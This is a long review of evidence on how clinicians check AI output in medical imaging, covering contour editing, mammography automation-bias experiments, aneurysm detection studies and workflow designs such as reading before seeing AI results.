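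People who start from a suggested value tend to adjust it too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A second reader can reveal errors when the two readers work independently, because their errors are often in different directions. If both start from the same AI contour, their remaining errors tend to be in the same direction, so their agreement is much less reassuring.

Arjmandi and colleagues consider automation bias, of which anchoring is one form, a possible explanation for their results. They also offer the more favourable explanation that the oncologists may have noticed the remaining errors and decided that the contours were good enough, because correcting the errors would take time and make little difference to the treatment. The study can't separate the two explanations, since nobody asked the oncologists why they stopped editing or recorded how long they took.

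The researchers calculated radiation doses for nine patients per oncologist, making a new treatment plan for each contour. Every plan met the hospital's limits, and coverage of the target did not differ significantly between the manual, edited and consensus contours. These results seem to suggest that the edited contours were good enough, but the researchers judged each plan against the contour it was made for. If a contour leaves out part of the prostate, a plan can cover the contour fully and still give that part too little radiation.

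They also calculated the dose that plans made for the consensus contours would deliver inside the manual and edited contours. In several cases the edited contours appeared better covered than the manual ones, even though they were less accurate. The AI had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, and a smaller target is easier to cover. It would be more useful to make the plan for the edited contour and calculate the dose inside the consensus contour.

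### Brain tumours with and without review

In *Diagnosing growth in low-grade gliomas*, Fathallah-Shaykh, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026) compared AI volumes before and after physicians reviewed them. They ran software from the company MRIMath on 653 MRI scans from 56 patients with gliomas, which are slow-growing brain tumours when low-grade, and seven people with other abnormalities. The contours were reviewed by 98 physicians, from residents to professors. The researchers then used a statistical test to look for the first scan on which each patient's volume had clearly changed.

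Without review, the AI missed growth in 4 of 48 cases and wrongly reported it in 4 of 16. With review, the researchers reported no errors, but they couldn't have found any among the gliomas because they used the reviewed volumes as the reference standard. If a physician accepted a contour that was too large and the test then showed growth, that result counted as correct.

This matters most for the 22 patients whose doctors had considered them stable. The reviewed volumes showed growth in 13 of them. The researchers interpret this as growth that the doctors had missed. They may well be right, since the original radiologists had judged the scans by eye and reported no measurements. But a physician who accepts slightly different contours on two scans could produce the same result, and the study has no independent contour to check against.

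The seven people with other abnormalities provide better evidence that review removes false alarms, because their diagnosis doesn't depend on the reviewed volumes. Clinicians had followed them for six years on average and decided that they probably didn't have gliomas. The unreviewed AI volumes showed growth in three of the seven, and the reviewed volumes showed none. But the group is very small, and an abnormality that isn't a tumour can still change in size.

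The physicians clearly edited the AI's contours, since the average Dice score between the original and reviewed versions was 0.877. But when two physicians reviewed the same scan, their contours differed by about as much, with an average score of 0.875. Some of the edits must therefore reflect differences between physicians rather than software errors. If a different physician reviews each of a patient's scans, these differences could add false changes to the patient's measured volumes.

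The paper gives the median review time as 2 minutes in one place and 1.18 minutes in another. Either figure supports the claim that checking is quick, but neither measures how much the physicians missed. At least one author is affiliated with MRIMath, so an independent test would be valuable.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Studies of contouring software often report how many contours experts accept without changes. *Anatomy-driven automated subsegmentation of pelvic and proximal femoral CT* (Rashed, Alabdulrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses fixed geometric rules to divide AI outlines of the pelvis and thigh bones into 81 smaller parts, such as the femoral neck. Two surgeons, both authors of the paper, checked all 81 parts on 100 normal scans and accepted 7,595 of the 8,100 parts (93.8%) without changes.

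Despite that high rate, only four of the 100 scans needed no correction. Each scan had 81 parts, so even a low error rate left several mistakes per patient, with a median of 4.5. The mistakes were mostly in the same places. The surgeons corrected the ischium, the lower rear part of the hip bone, in 67.5% of cases and the femoral neck in 41%, while 51 of the 81 parts never needed correction. A surgeon with little time can therefore look at the ischium first.

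The acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted parts were accurate. The researchers calculated Dice scores only for the 505 parts that the surgeons corrected. The median was 0.94, but the surgeons made their corrections by editing the program's contours, so anything they left unchanged counted as a perfect match.

The study gives some idea of how much a single reviewer misses, because the two surgeons first checked every part without seeing each other's decisions. They disagreed on 172 parts. From this number and their kappa of 0.781, we can calculate that each surgeon flagged about 415 parts on average. Together they corrected 505, so one surgeon working alone would have left about one in six of these errors in place. The true share is probably higher, since both surgeons may have missed some errors.

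The researchers also tested the program on 60 patients with fractures, deformities or other disease, this time comparing its contours with ones a surgeon had drawn by hand. The median Dice score was 0.97. This is much stronger evidence of accuracy than the acceptance rate, though it covers only the larger structures rather than all 81 parts.

A high acceptance rate can be a sign of poor checking. Suppose a program draws 100 contours and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who finds all 10 accepts 90%, one who finds five accepts 95%, and one who never looks accepts 100%. A rate of 95% could also come from a careful reviewer using a better program that makes only five errors. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many contours were wrong to begin with.

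Acceptance also varies widely between users. In *Contouring in transition*, Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) surveyed radiotherapy staff in German-speaking countries, 107 of whom used AI contouring in routine care. About 11% said they could accept 80% to 100% of organ contours without correction, while 17% said four out of five cases needed correcting. The rates did not differ significantly between software products, professions or types of hospital, so some of the variation could come from how strict each person is. However, these are estimates from memory, and only 12% of those invited took part.

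Linear measurements have the same problem. A review by Romei and colleagues describes a 2005 study in which radiologists and oncologists accepted 75% of a computer's mesothelioma thickness measurements without changing them. The review calls this encouraging. It means less work for the reader, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many of the accepted lines were in the right place.

### Changing a proposed number

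Cardiologists make a similar choice when they accept or change a first estimate of ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A sonographer usually gets this first value by tracing the chamber on an ultrasound video. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,495 heart scans so that the first value came from either a sonographer or AI, and the cardiologists didn't know which.

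The cardiologists changed the value by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the AI scans and 27.2% of the sonographer scans. Because they were blinded to the source of each value, greater faith in AI can't explain the difference. Anchoring can't easily explain it either, since it should affect both groups. The AI's values most likely needed less correction.

A cardiologist had already reported each scan in routine care, which also gave the researchers a reference that didn't depend on the new starting value. The final values differed from these earlier reports by an average of 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 points in the sonographer group. This is further evidence in favour of the AI, although the earlier reports are not a true gold standard.

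The trial's results are also weak evidence of anchoring. In the AI group, more than four fifths of the cardiologists' final values were within 5 points of the AI's suggestion, but the final values differed by an average of 6.3 points from an earlier reading of the same scan. The final values therefore tended to be closer to the suggestion than two separate readings are to each other. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would AI values that were more accurate than the earlier reports.

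### Planting errors on purpose

The best way to find out how many errors clinicians catch is to add errors deliberately. Researchers would take contours that several experts had agreed on and alter some of them by a known amount, for example by moving the whole edge outwards by half a millimetre, deleting the last two slices or including a neighbouring vessel. Clinicians would review the altered and unaltered contours in random order, under normal time pressure, and the researchers would count how many of the added errors the clinicians corrected.

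None of the studies of ARTIMES, prostate contours, gliomas, pelvic bones or ejection fractions tested clinicians with deliberately wrong AI results. Researchers have done this with AI findings, for example on mammograms, but few such experiments seem to exist for contours and volumes. As a result, nobody can yet say reliably how often a clinician reviewing an AI volume would notice that it is 20% too large.

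Such an experiment would also have to measure false corrections, because a reviewer who redraws every contour would remove all the planted errors but spoil some contours that were right. The size of each planted error should relate to a decision. For example, if a mesothelioma's smallest volume was 300 mL, the experiment could measure how often reviewers notice an extra 72 mL, which is enough to record progression in a tumour that hasn't grown.

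## How often do readers accept wrong AI findings?

In experiments with wrong AI findings, readers have accepted anywhere from a small minority to most of them. The rate varied with the readers' experience, the kind of mistake and how the researchers defined a mistake.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a BI-RADS category, which largely determines whether a woman has a biopsy. In these experiments the scale ran from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

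The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the 11 with moderate experience, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The five most experienced radiologists were more accurate, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the lead researcher was surprised that the wrong suggestions affected them so much.

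Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If the least experienced group would have got 55% right unaided, for example, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35, so wrong suggestions would account for only part of the 60-point gap. Sánchez also cautions against applying the figures to practice, since the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

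A newer experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used subtler mistakes. The researchers took a real program's suggestions for 200 mammograms and moved 30% of them by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When six radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after their first reading, they changed a correct category to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). They would probably have made some of the errors in the 36% anyway, because they were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases when reading without AI.

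### Cancers that a commercial program missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial program, Lunit. The ten readers came from the NHS breast screening programme in the UK and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The readers saw every mark that scored 10 or more.

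The researchers chose the cases so that the program would often be wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 mammograms from healthy women. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women. The right answers came from biopsies or three years of follow-up.

Of the 14 cancers that the program missed, a typical reader found ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%).

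On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader cleared three of these healthy women without AI and five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which the program placed three marks with low scores of 10 to 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them about an area that would otherwise have worried them.

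However, both results could have a cause other than automation bias. All ten readers worked alone first and with AI second. If they had become less willing to call women back by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Having half the readers start with AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The readers' low specificity without AI also shows that the test was unusual. They cleared only 21% of the healthy women in that group, while radiologists in the Swedish MASAI screening trial cleared 98.5%. The mammograms must have been unusually difficult, or readers may call women back more freely in a test, where no one actually has to return. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers also acknowledge as limits that they tested one company's software and that the readers had little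 experience of using AI.

### What the eye tracking can show

Eye trackers record fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. When Taib and colleagues' readers looked at the cancers that the program had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 pauses compared with 14. On the false alarms, the median pause was 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.)

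The researchers interpret these changes as reduced search effort. The changes are in the direction expected from automation bias, but one fewer pause can hardly explain by itself why readers missed so many more cancers. The number of pauses per second also doesn't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

Hall reports that readers' gaze changed only when the program was wrong. But when the program marks nothing, readers can't tell from the screen whether it has missed a cancer or correctly cleared a healthy woman. Readers who relax when they see no marks should therefore relax in both cases. The study included only six correctly cleared women, so it could easily have missed a change in readers' gaze in those cases.

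In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, even though they looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that readers located lesions sooner with computer marks but spent longer on the whole image. Gaze data can therefore suggest why readers made a mistake, but researchers still have to measure accuracy to know whether AI helped.

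### False alarms on brain scans

An aneurysm is a weak, bulging section of an artery that can burst. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. On half of the scans, a commercial AI program had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each session mixed the two kinds of reading, unlike the sessions in Taib and colleagues' study.

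The three least experienced readers were residents (doctors still training as radiologists) with no more than a year in neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the harmless structures "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarms, they gave that rating in only seven. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these structures, up from nine. The three moderately experienced readers changed less, giving the rating 14 times instead of 18, and the three most experienced gave it 19 times whether or not they saw the false alarms.

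With the same program, the residents found all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it. Average reading time for the whole group fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The researchers did not test the readers on aneurysms that the program had missed, so we don't know whether the faster readings were less thorough. Many readers assumed that the program rarely missed aneurysms and were not very concerned about misses, which could make them prone to omission errors.

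In everyday use, a much larger share of the alarms would be false. Kim and colleagues consider a program with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, used in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. Of 10,000 people, 200 have an aneurysm and the program flags 182 of them. It also flags 1,617 of the 9,800 others, so only about one alarm in ten is real. (The paper gives 11.3%, which is the ratio of true alarms to false ones.) Radiologists who see this many false alarms may learn to doubt them, in which case the experiment would overstate how often they accept one. But even if they ordered follow-up scans for a tenth of the false alarms, about 160 people would be scanned unnecessarily.

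### How much experience helps

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 residents on a newer kind of AI output, cancer risk estimates from a large language model. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast cases as text, each with a risk estimate, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each resident saw some cases with a sensible estimate and others with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers scored whether the resident chose the right next step, such as a biopsy.

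The table compares the least and most experienced readers in three of these experiments.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right category, after a correct and a wrong suggestion | 80% and 20% | 82% and 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless structure rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI and with a false alarm | 63% and 23% | 63% and 63% |
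| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right next step, after a correct and a wrong risk estimate | 77% and 45% | 91% and 89% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but the most experienced groups had only five, three and ten people. The senior residents may have resisted the wrong risk estimates so well because the text already described what the images showed. Anyone who knew what those findings usually mean could see that the estimate didn't fit. With a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to notice the abnormality, which may be why Taib and colleagues' readers still missed so many cancers despite a median of 14 years' experience.

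Junior readers don't follow AI blindly either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed 223 breasts, then saw the AI's results alongside their own earlier categories. They changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 categories. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents recognised 72.0% before seeing the AI's results and 82.3% after. Some of that improvement may come from the second look, since no group looked twice without AI. The study used consecutive patients and the program's real output, so the residents probably saw far fewer wrong suggestions than readers in the experiments with deliberate mistakes.

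The lowest rate comes from a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), in which 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI improved their results overall, but the study found an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate counts only cases in which an expert abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' figures also include readers who might have been wrong anyway. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

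### How much AI has to help to break even

Readers can miss some cancers because of AI and still find more cancers overall. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. If readers respond as Taib and colleagues' readers did, they will find 39 of those 100 with AI, compared with 71 without it. To make up for the 32 they lose, they must find 32 more of the 900 cancers that the AI marked, which would raise their sensitivity on those 900 by about 3.6 percentage points.

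If the AI misses a share m of all cancers, and sensitivity on those cancers falls by L points, the gain needed on the others is

gain = L × m / (1 − m)

With L = 32, readers need to gain 1.7 points if the AI misses 5% of cancers, 8 points if it misses 20%, and 13.7 points if it misses 30%. The same degree of automation bias therefore does much more harm when the AI is less sensitive.

Even 3.6 points could be hard to gain if the readers are already good. If they would find 800 of the 900 marked cancers without help, the AI would have to help them find about a third of the remaining 100. The 32-point loss is also uncertain because it comes from ten readers and 14 cancers. Counting cancers also gives each one equal weight, although missing a fast-growing cancer does more harm than missing a slow one.

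### Why test results don't transfer directly to screening

In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. In the MASAI trial, screening found or missed about eight cancers per 1,000 women. If an AI program missed a tenth of these, a reader would encounter a cancer the AI had missed about once in every 1,250 women.

Readers may do worse when AI mistakes are this rare, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites work by Kunar and colleagues in which accurate computer marks reduced this effect but inaccurate marks led people to miss more cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a test set with many cancers may make readers more alert, and so better at correcting errors than they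 would be in routine screening.

But readers may also do better in practice. They can learn where a particular program tends to fail, which a volunteer can't do in a single session. They also know that a real patient depends on the result. The experiments are good evidence that wrong AI findings can mislead readers, but we can't use them to estimate how many cancers a screening programme misses for this reason.

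### Evidence from routine care

MASAI gives the strongest evidence that AI helps in practice because it is a randomised trial. Its most relevant result here is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. If readers often overlooked cancers because the AI had not marked them, many of those cancers should appear as interval cancers.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger ones (38 compared with 48). Readers may still have missed some cancers because of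 the AI, but the higher overall sensitivity suggests that it helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

Results from ordinary use are harder to interpret without random assignment. In Germany's breast screening programme, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who used the AI viewer to read mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of the two viewers would have set easy cases against difficult ones, so the researchers changed their analysis plan when they found out.

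In a September 2026 study, researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, ran Aidoc's aneurysm detection software on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries while radiologists read the same scans as usual, without seeing its results. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the software identified 55 cases with real aneurysms that were not in the radiologists' reports. Adding these would have raised the number detected by 39%.

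Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports that the software also missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found, and that 46 of its 101 extra findings were false alarms. From these figures and the published sensitivities, we can calculate that the radiologists found about 140 of 195 known aneurysms and the software about 165. Both shares are probably too high, because specialists reviewed only the scans on which the software and radiologists disagreed, so any aneurysm that both missed would not have been counted.

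The benefit also depended on where patients had their scans. Among hospital inpatients, the software found 18 extra aneurysms with seven false alarms, according to Darik News' *Изкуственият интелект открива повече мозъчни аневризми при изследвания*. Among outpatients, it found only four, with more false alarms than real aneurysms. The radiologists never saw the software's results, so the study measures the potential benefit and can't show which of the 55 they would have accepted.

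An older study of a different Aidoc product, which alerted radiologists to possible bleeding in the brain, found no such benefit when radiologists did see the results. Savage and colleagues studied 9,954 head CT scans from 2021, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that radiologists' accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly with and without the software, and that their specificity was higher without it.

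### How the reference standard changes the result

Researchers have to know that a finding was wrong before they can say a reader wrongly accepted it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much can depend on knowing this. They asked 51 high-school students with no medical training to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers deliberately chose an imperfect program and X-rays on which it was right 70% of the time, according to the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from.

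By those labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays again and judged 23 of the 50 to be borderline. On the 27 clear ones, accuracy by the panel's grades rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, but the main analysis found no significant gain.

Most of the original gain came from the borderline knees, where seeing the AI's result raised students' agreement with the original labels by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the clear ones. The program had learned from other X-rays in the same collection, so it tended to steer students towards that collection's labels where the correct answer was most doubtful.

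The choice of standard also changed which readings counted as over-reliance. For example, if a knee was originally labeled healthy but the panel graded it as arthritic, a student who agreed with the AI that it had arthritis would have accepted a false alarm by the original label but been correct by the panel's grade. Across all readings, the measured rate of over-reliance was 15.6% with the original labels on 50 knees and 7.8% with the panel's grades on the 27 clear ones.

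Even the direction of the students' mistakes depended on whether the researchers counted borderline knees as healthy or arthritic, though the students' answers were the same in both analyses. When the researchers counted these knees as healthy, students had accepted a false alarm in 247 of 354 over-reliance errors. When they counted them as arthritic, students had accepted the AI's failure to detect arthritis in all 533 errors.

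The panel wasn't necessarily right either, because its members often disagreed (kappa 0.38 for whether a knee had arthritis). This is less of a problem in the study by Taib and colleagues, who used biopsies and follow-up, than in the one by Kim and colleagues, whose experts judged nearly all the aneurysms from the same MRI scans the readers saw.

### Reasonable deference and the opposite error

Readers who agree with a wrong AI finding may have already made the same mistake on their own. In Baltay and colleagues' study, students gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. On the 27 clear knees, their final answer agreed with a wrong AI answer in about 107 readings, but they changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 40 times. So in at least 67 of the 107 readings, the student had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer.

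Following a tool that is usually right can also be sensible. Suppose a program is right in 95% of cases and a radiologist in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree about 185 times, and the program will be right in about 142 of those. A radiologist who always defers to the program will accept all 50 of its mistakes but will still be right more often than when working alone. However, such a radiologist adds nothing to the program's accuracy. It would be better to defer when the image is unclear and overrule the program when the image clearly contradicts it.

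High overall accuracy can also make readers too confident in a negative result. In Kim and colleagues' example of 10,000 people, 98% have no aneurysm. Among the roughly 8,200 people for whom the program flags nothing, 99.8% have no aneurysm, which is only 1.8 percentage points higher. The radiologist's search is meant to find the 18 aneurysms that the program missed, so a reader who skips it will usually be right but will miss all 18.

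Readers may also act on a finding they don't believe. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

Readers also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. By the panel's grades, the students in Baltay and colleagues' study rejected a correct AI answer in 11.4% of readings and accepted a wrong one in 7.8%. They accepted 35% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 15% of its right ones, but rejecting correct advice caused more errors in total because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. Radiologists might reject correct advice less often than students do, but an experiment that counts only the wrong findings readers accept will miss this harm.

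The Northwell aneurysm study illustrates how much under-reliance could matter. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software missed. If seeing its results had reduced their sensitivity on those by the same proportion as in Taib and colleagues' test, they would have lost about 14. To break even, they would have needed to accept 14 of the software's 55 extra aneurysms, or about one in four. If they had accepted all 55, their net gain would have been about 41. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies a result from mammograms to CT scans. But a radiologist who had become tired of false alarms and dismissed three quarters of the software's findings could lose nearly all of its benefit.

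## Which ways of working lead to better checking?

A department that installs imaging AI has to decide when radiologists see the AI's results and whether a person reads every scan. It can choose from four main arrangements, which programmes often combine.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist sees the AI result from the start | Findings the radiologist would have overlooked, and wrong marks that look doubtful | One reading, often a faster one |
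| The radiologist answers first, then sees the AI result and may revise | The same errors, plus findings the AI missed, because the radiologist has already searched without it | A full unaided reading and a comparison |
| The AI and a radiologist read separately, and a panel settles disagreements | Any error that only one of them makes | One human reading fewer if the AI replaces a radiologist, but more arbitration |
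| The AI reads some scans alone and people read the rest | Human and AI errors on the shared scans, but no AI errors on the scans it reads alone | The largest saving |

### Showing the AI result from the start

When the AI's marks are already on the scan, the radiologist can go straight to them but may search the rest of the image less carefully. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a Munich study in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial programs. They read faster with AI, but no program consistently made them more accurate, and some led to more false positives. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists who scored the same scans twice were about as consistent with AI as without it.

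### Answering before seeing the AI

According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved AI products are meant to be used after the radiologist has read the images unaided. This might preserve independent judgement because the radiologist has to search the whole image without AI marks to guide them. They also weigh the evidence before the AI's answer can influence what they notice. But people are reluctant to reverse a decision, so radiologists who read first could reject the AI's answer when it is right.

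*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to give their own answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% of findings, compared with 91%). After seeing its results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers.

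Their independence helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, the group that answered first was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the group that answered first was right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. If these differences are real, answering first improves accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right, so it produces more correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. However, the differences are small compared with their uncertainty, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

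Answering first did not take longer either. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though reading times varied so much that such a small study could easily miss a difference. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) argues that an independent first reading gives up some of the time AI could save. That seems likely for software whose main benefit is a faster search.

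Recording their own answer first did little to protect radiologists from the AI's errors in the Milan mammography experiment, where they still switched from a correct category to the AI's wrong one in 34% of the altered cases. The veterinary radiologists almost never changed their answers, perhaps because doing so meant switching between "present" and "absent", while the Milan radiologists only had to move one step along the BI-RADS scale.

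In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found no clear effect of order. Eight radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans, answering before they saw the AI's result. At least 30 days later, they received a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's, then read 100 scans with the AI's result visible from the start. They followed the AI more often the second time, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers changed the order and added feedback at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

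If a department asks for a first answer, that answer should include the next step for the patient. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment, residents sometimes chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate, which a record of the category alone would not have shown.

### Separate readers and arbitration

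Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. AI can replace one of them or join as a third reader. If a radiologist doesn't see the AI's answer, it can't influence their reading, and an error that only one reader makes shows up as a disagreement.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. AuntMinnie reported that AI with one radiologist performed on a par with two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

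Automation bias can still affect the consensus meeting, where radiologists look at the AI's marks. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers. The AI had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A panel that looked only at the mark in one of those 11 cases could correctly dismiss it and still miss the cancer elsewhere.

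An experiment in Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a less independent form of checking, in which four radiologists reviewed marks made by either an AI program or another radiologist and made the final decision. The first reader, whether human or AI, had missed a cancer in 52 readings and raised a false alarm in 394. The second readers found 20 of the missed cancers (38%) and removed 193 of the false alarms (49%). They also dismissed 13 correct marks and added 55 false alarms.

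The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI raised more false alarms, and the second readers did not remove enough of them. They disagreed with the AI in about 20% of readings and with another radiologist in 7%. In a programme that sends every disagreement to a panel, the extra disagreements could use up much of the time saved. The rates would differ in ordinary screening, where cancers are much rarer.

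### Should people check everything, or should AI read some scans alone?

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MASAI trial used AI to divide the work while still having a radiologist read every mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks, then with them.

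With this arrangement, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The interim results included more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue (60 compared with 38), which Conti and colleagues see as a possible concern because some of them might never cause harm. The European panel is more reassured because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

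Supporters of dividing the work can cite this result because many mammograms did not need a second radiologist, but so can supporters of human review, because a radiologist still read every one. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores and how much from the marks.

The strongest argument for completely dividing the work between radiologists and AI comes from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues with 227 radiologists. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports that 159 of them each read 60 chest X-rays in one version of the experiment, which varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and the patient's history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, according to a summary by Empirical Economics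 of AI.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own opinion. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement based on different information. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI, not both. Chen, Liu and colleagues' prostate results support this conclusion, since radiologists with AI did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. However, a majority vote among several radiologists with AI did better than the AI, so human review can improve on the AI's results if a department can afford several readers.

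Evidence for leaving mammograms entirely to AI is weaker because it comes mainly from old scans. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations. Sending radiologists only the examinations with high AI scores would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers the programme had found. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, with two readings each, and finds 600 cancers, that would mean about 140,000 fewer human readings and 16 missed cancers. Old scans cannot show how radiologists would behave under the new system. They might flag more or fewer women when their reading list contains a higher share of cancers, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out.

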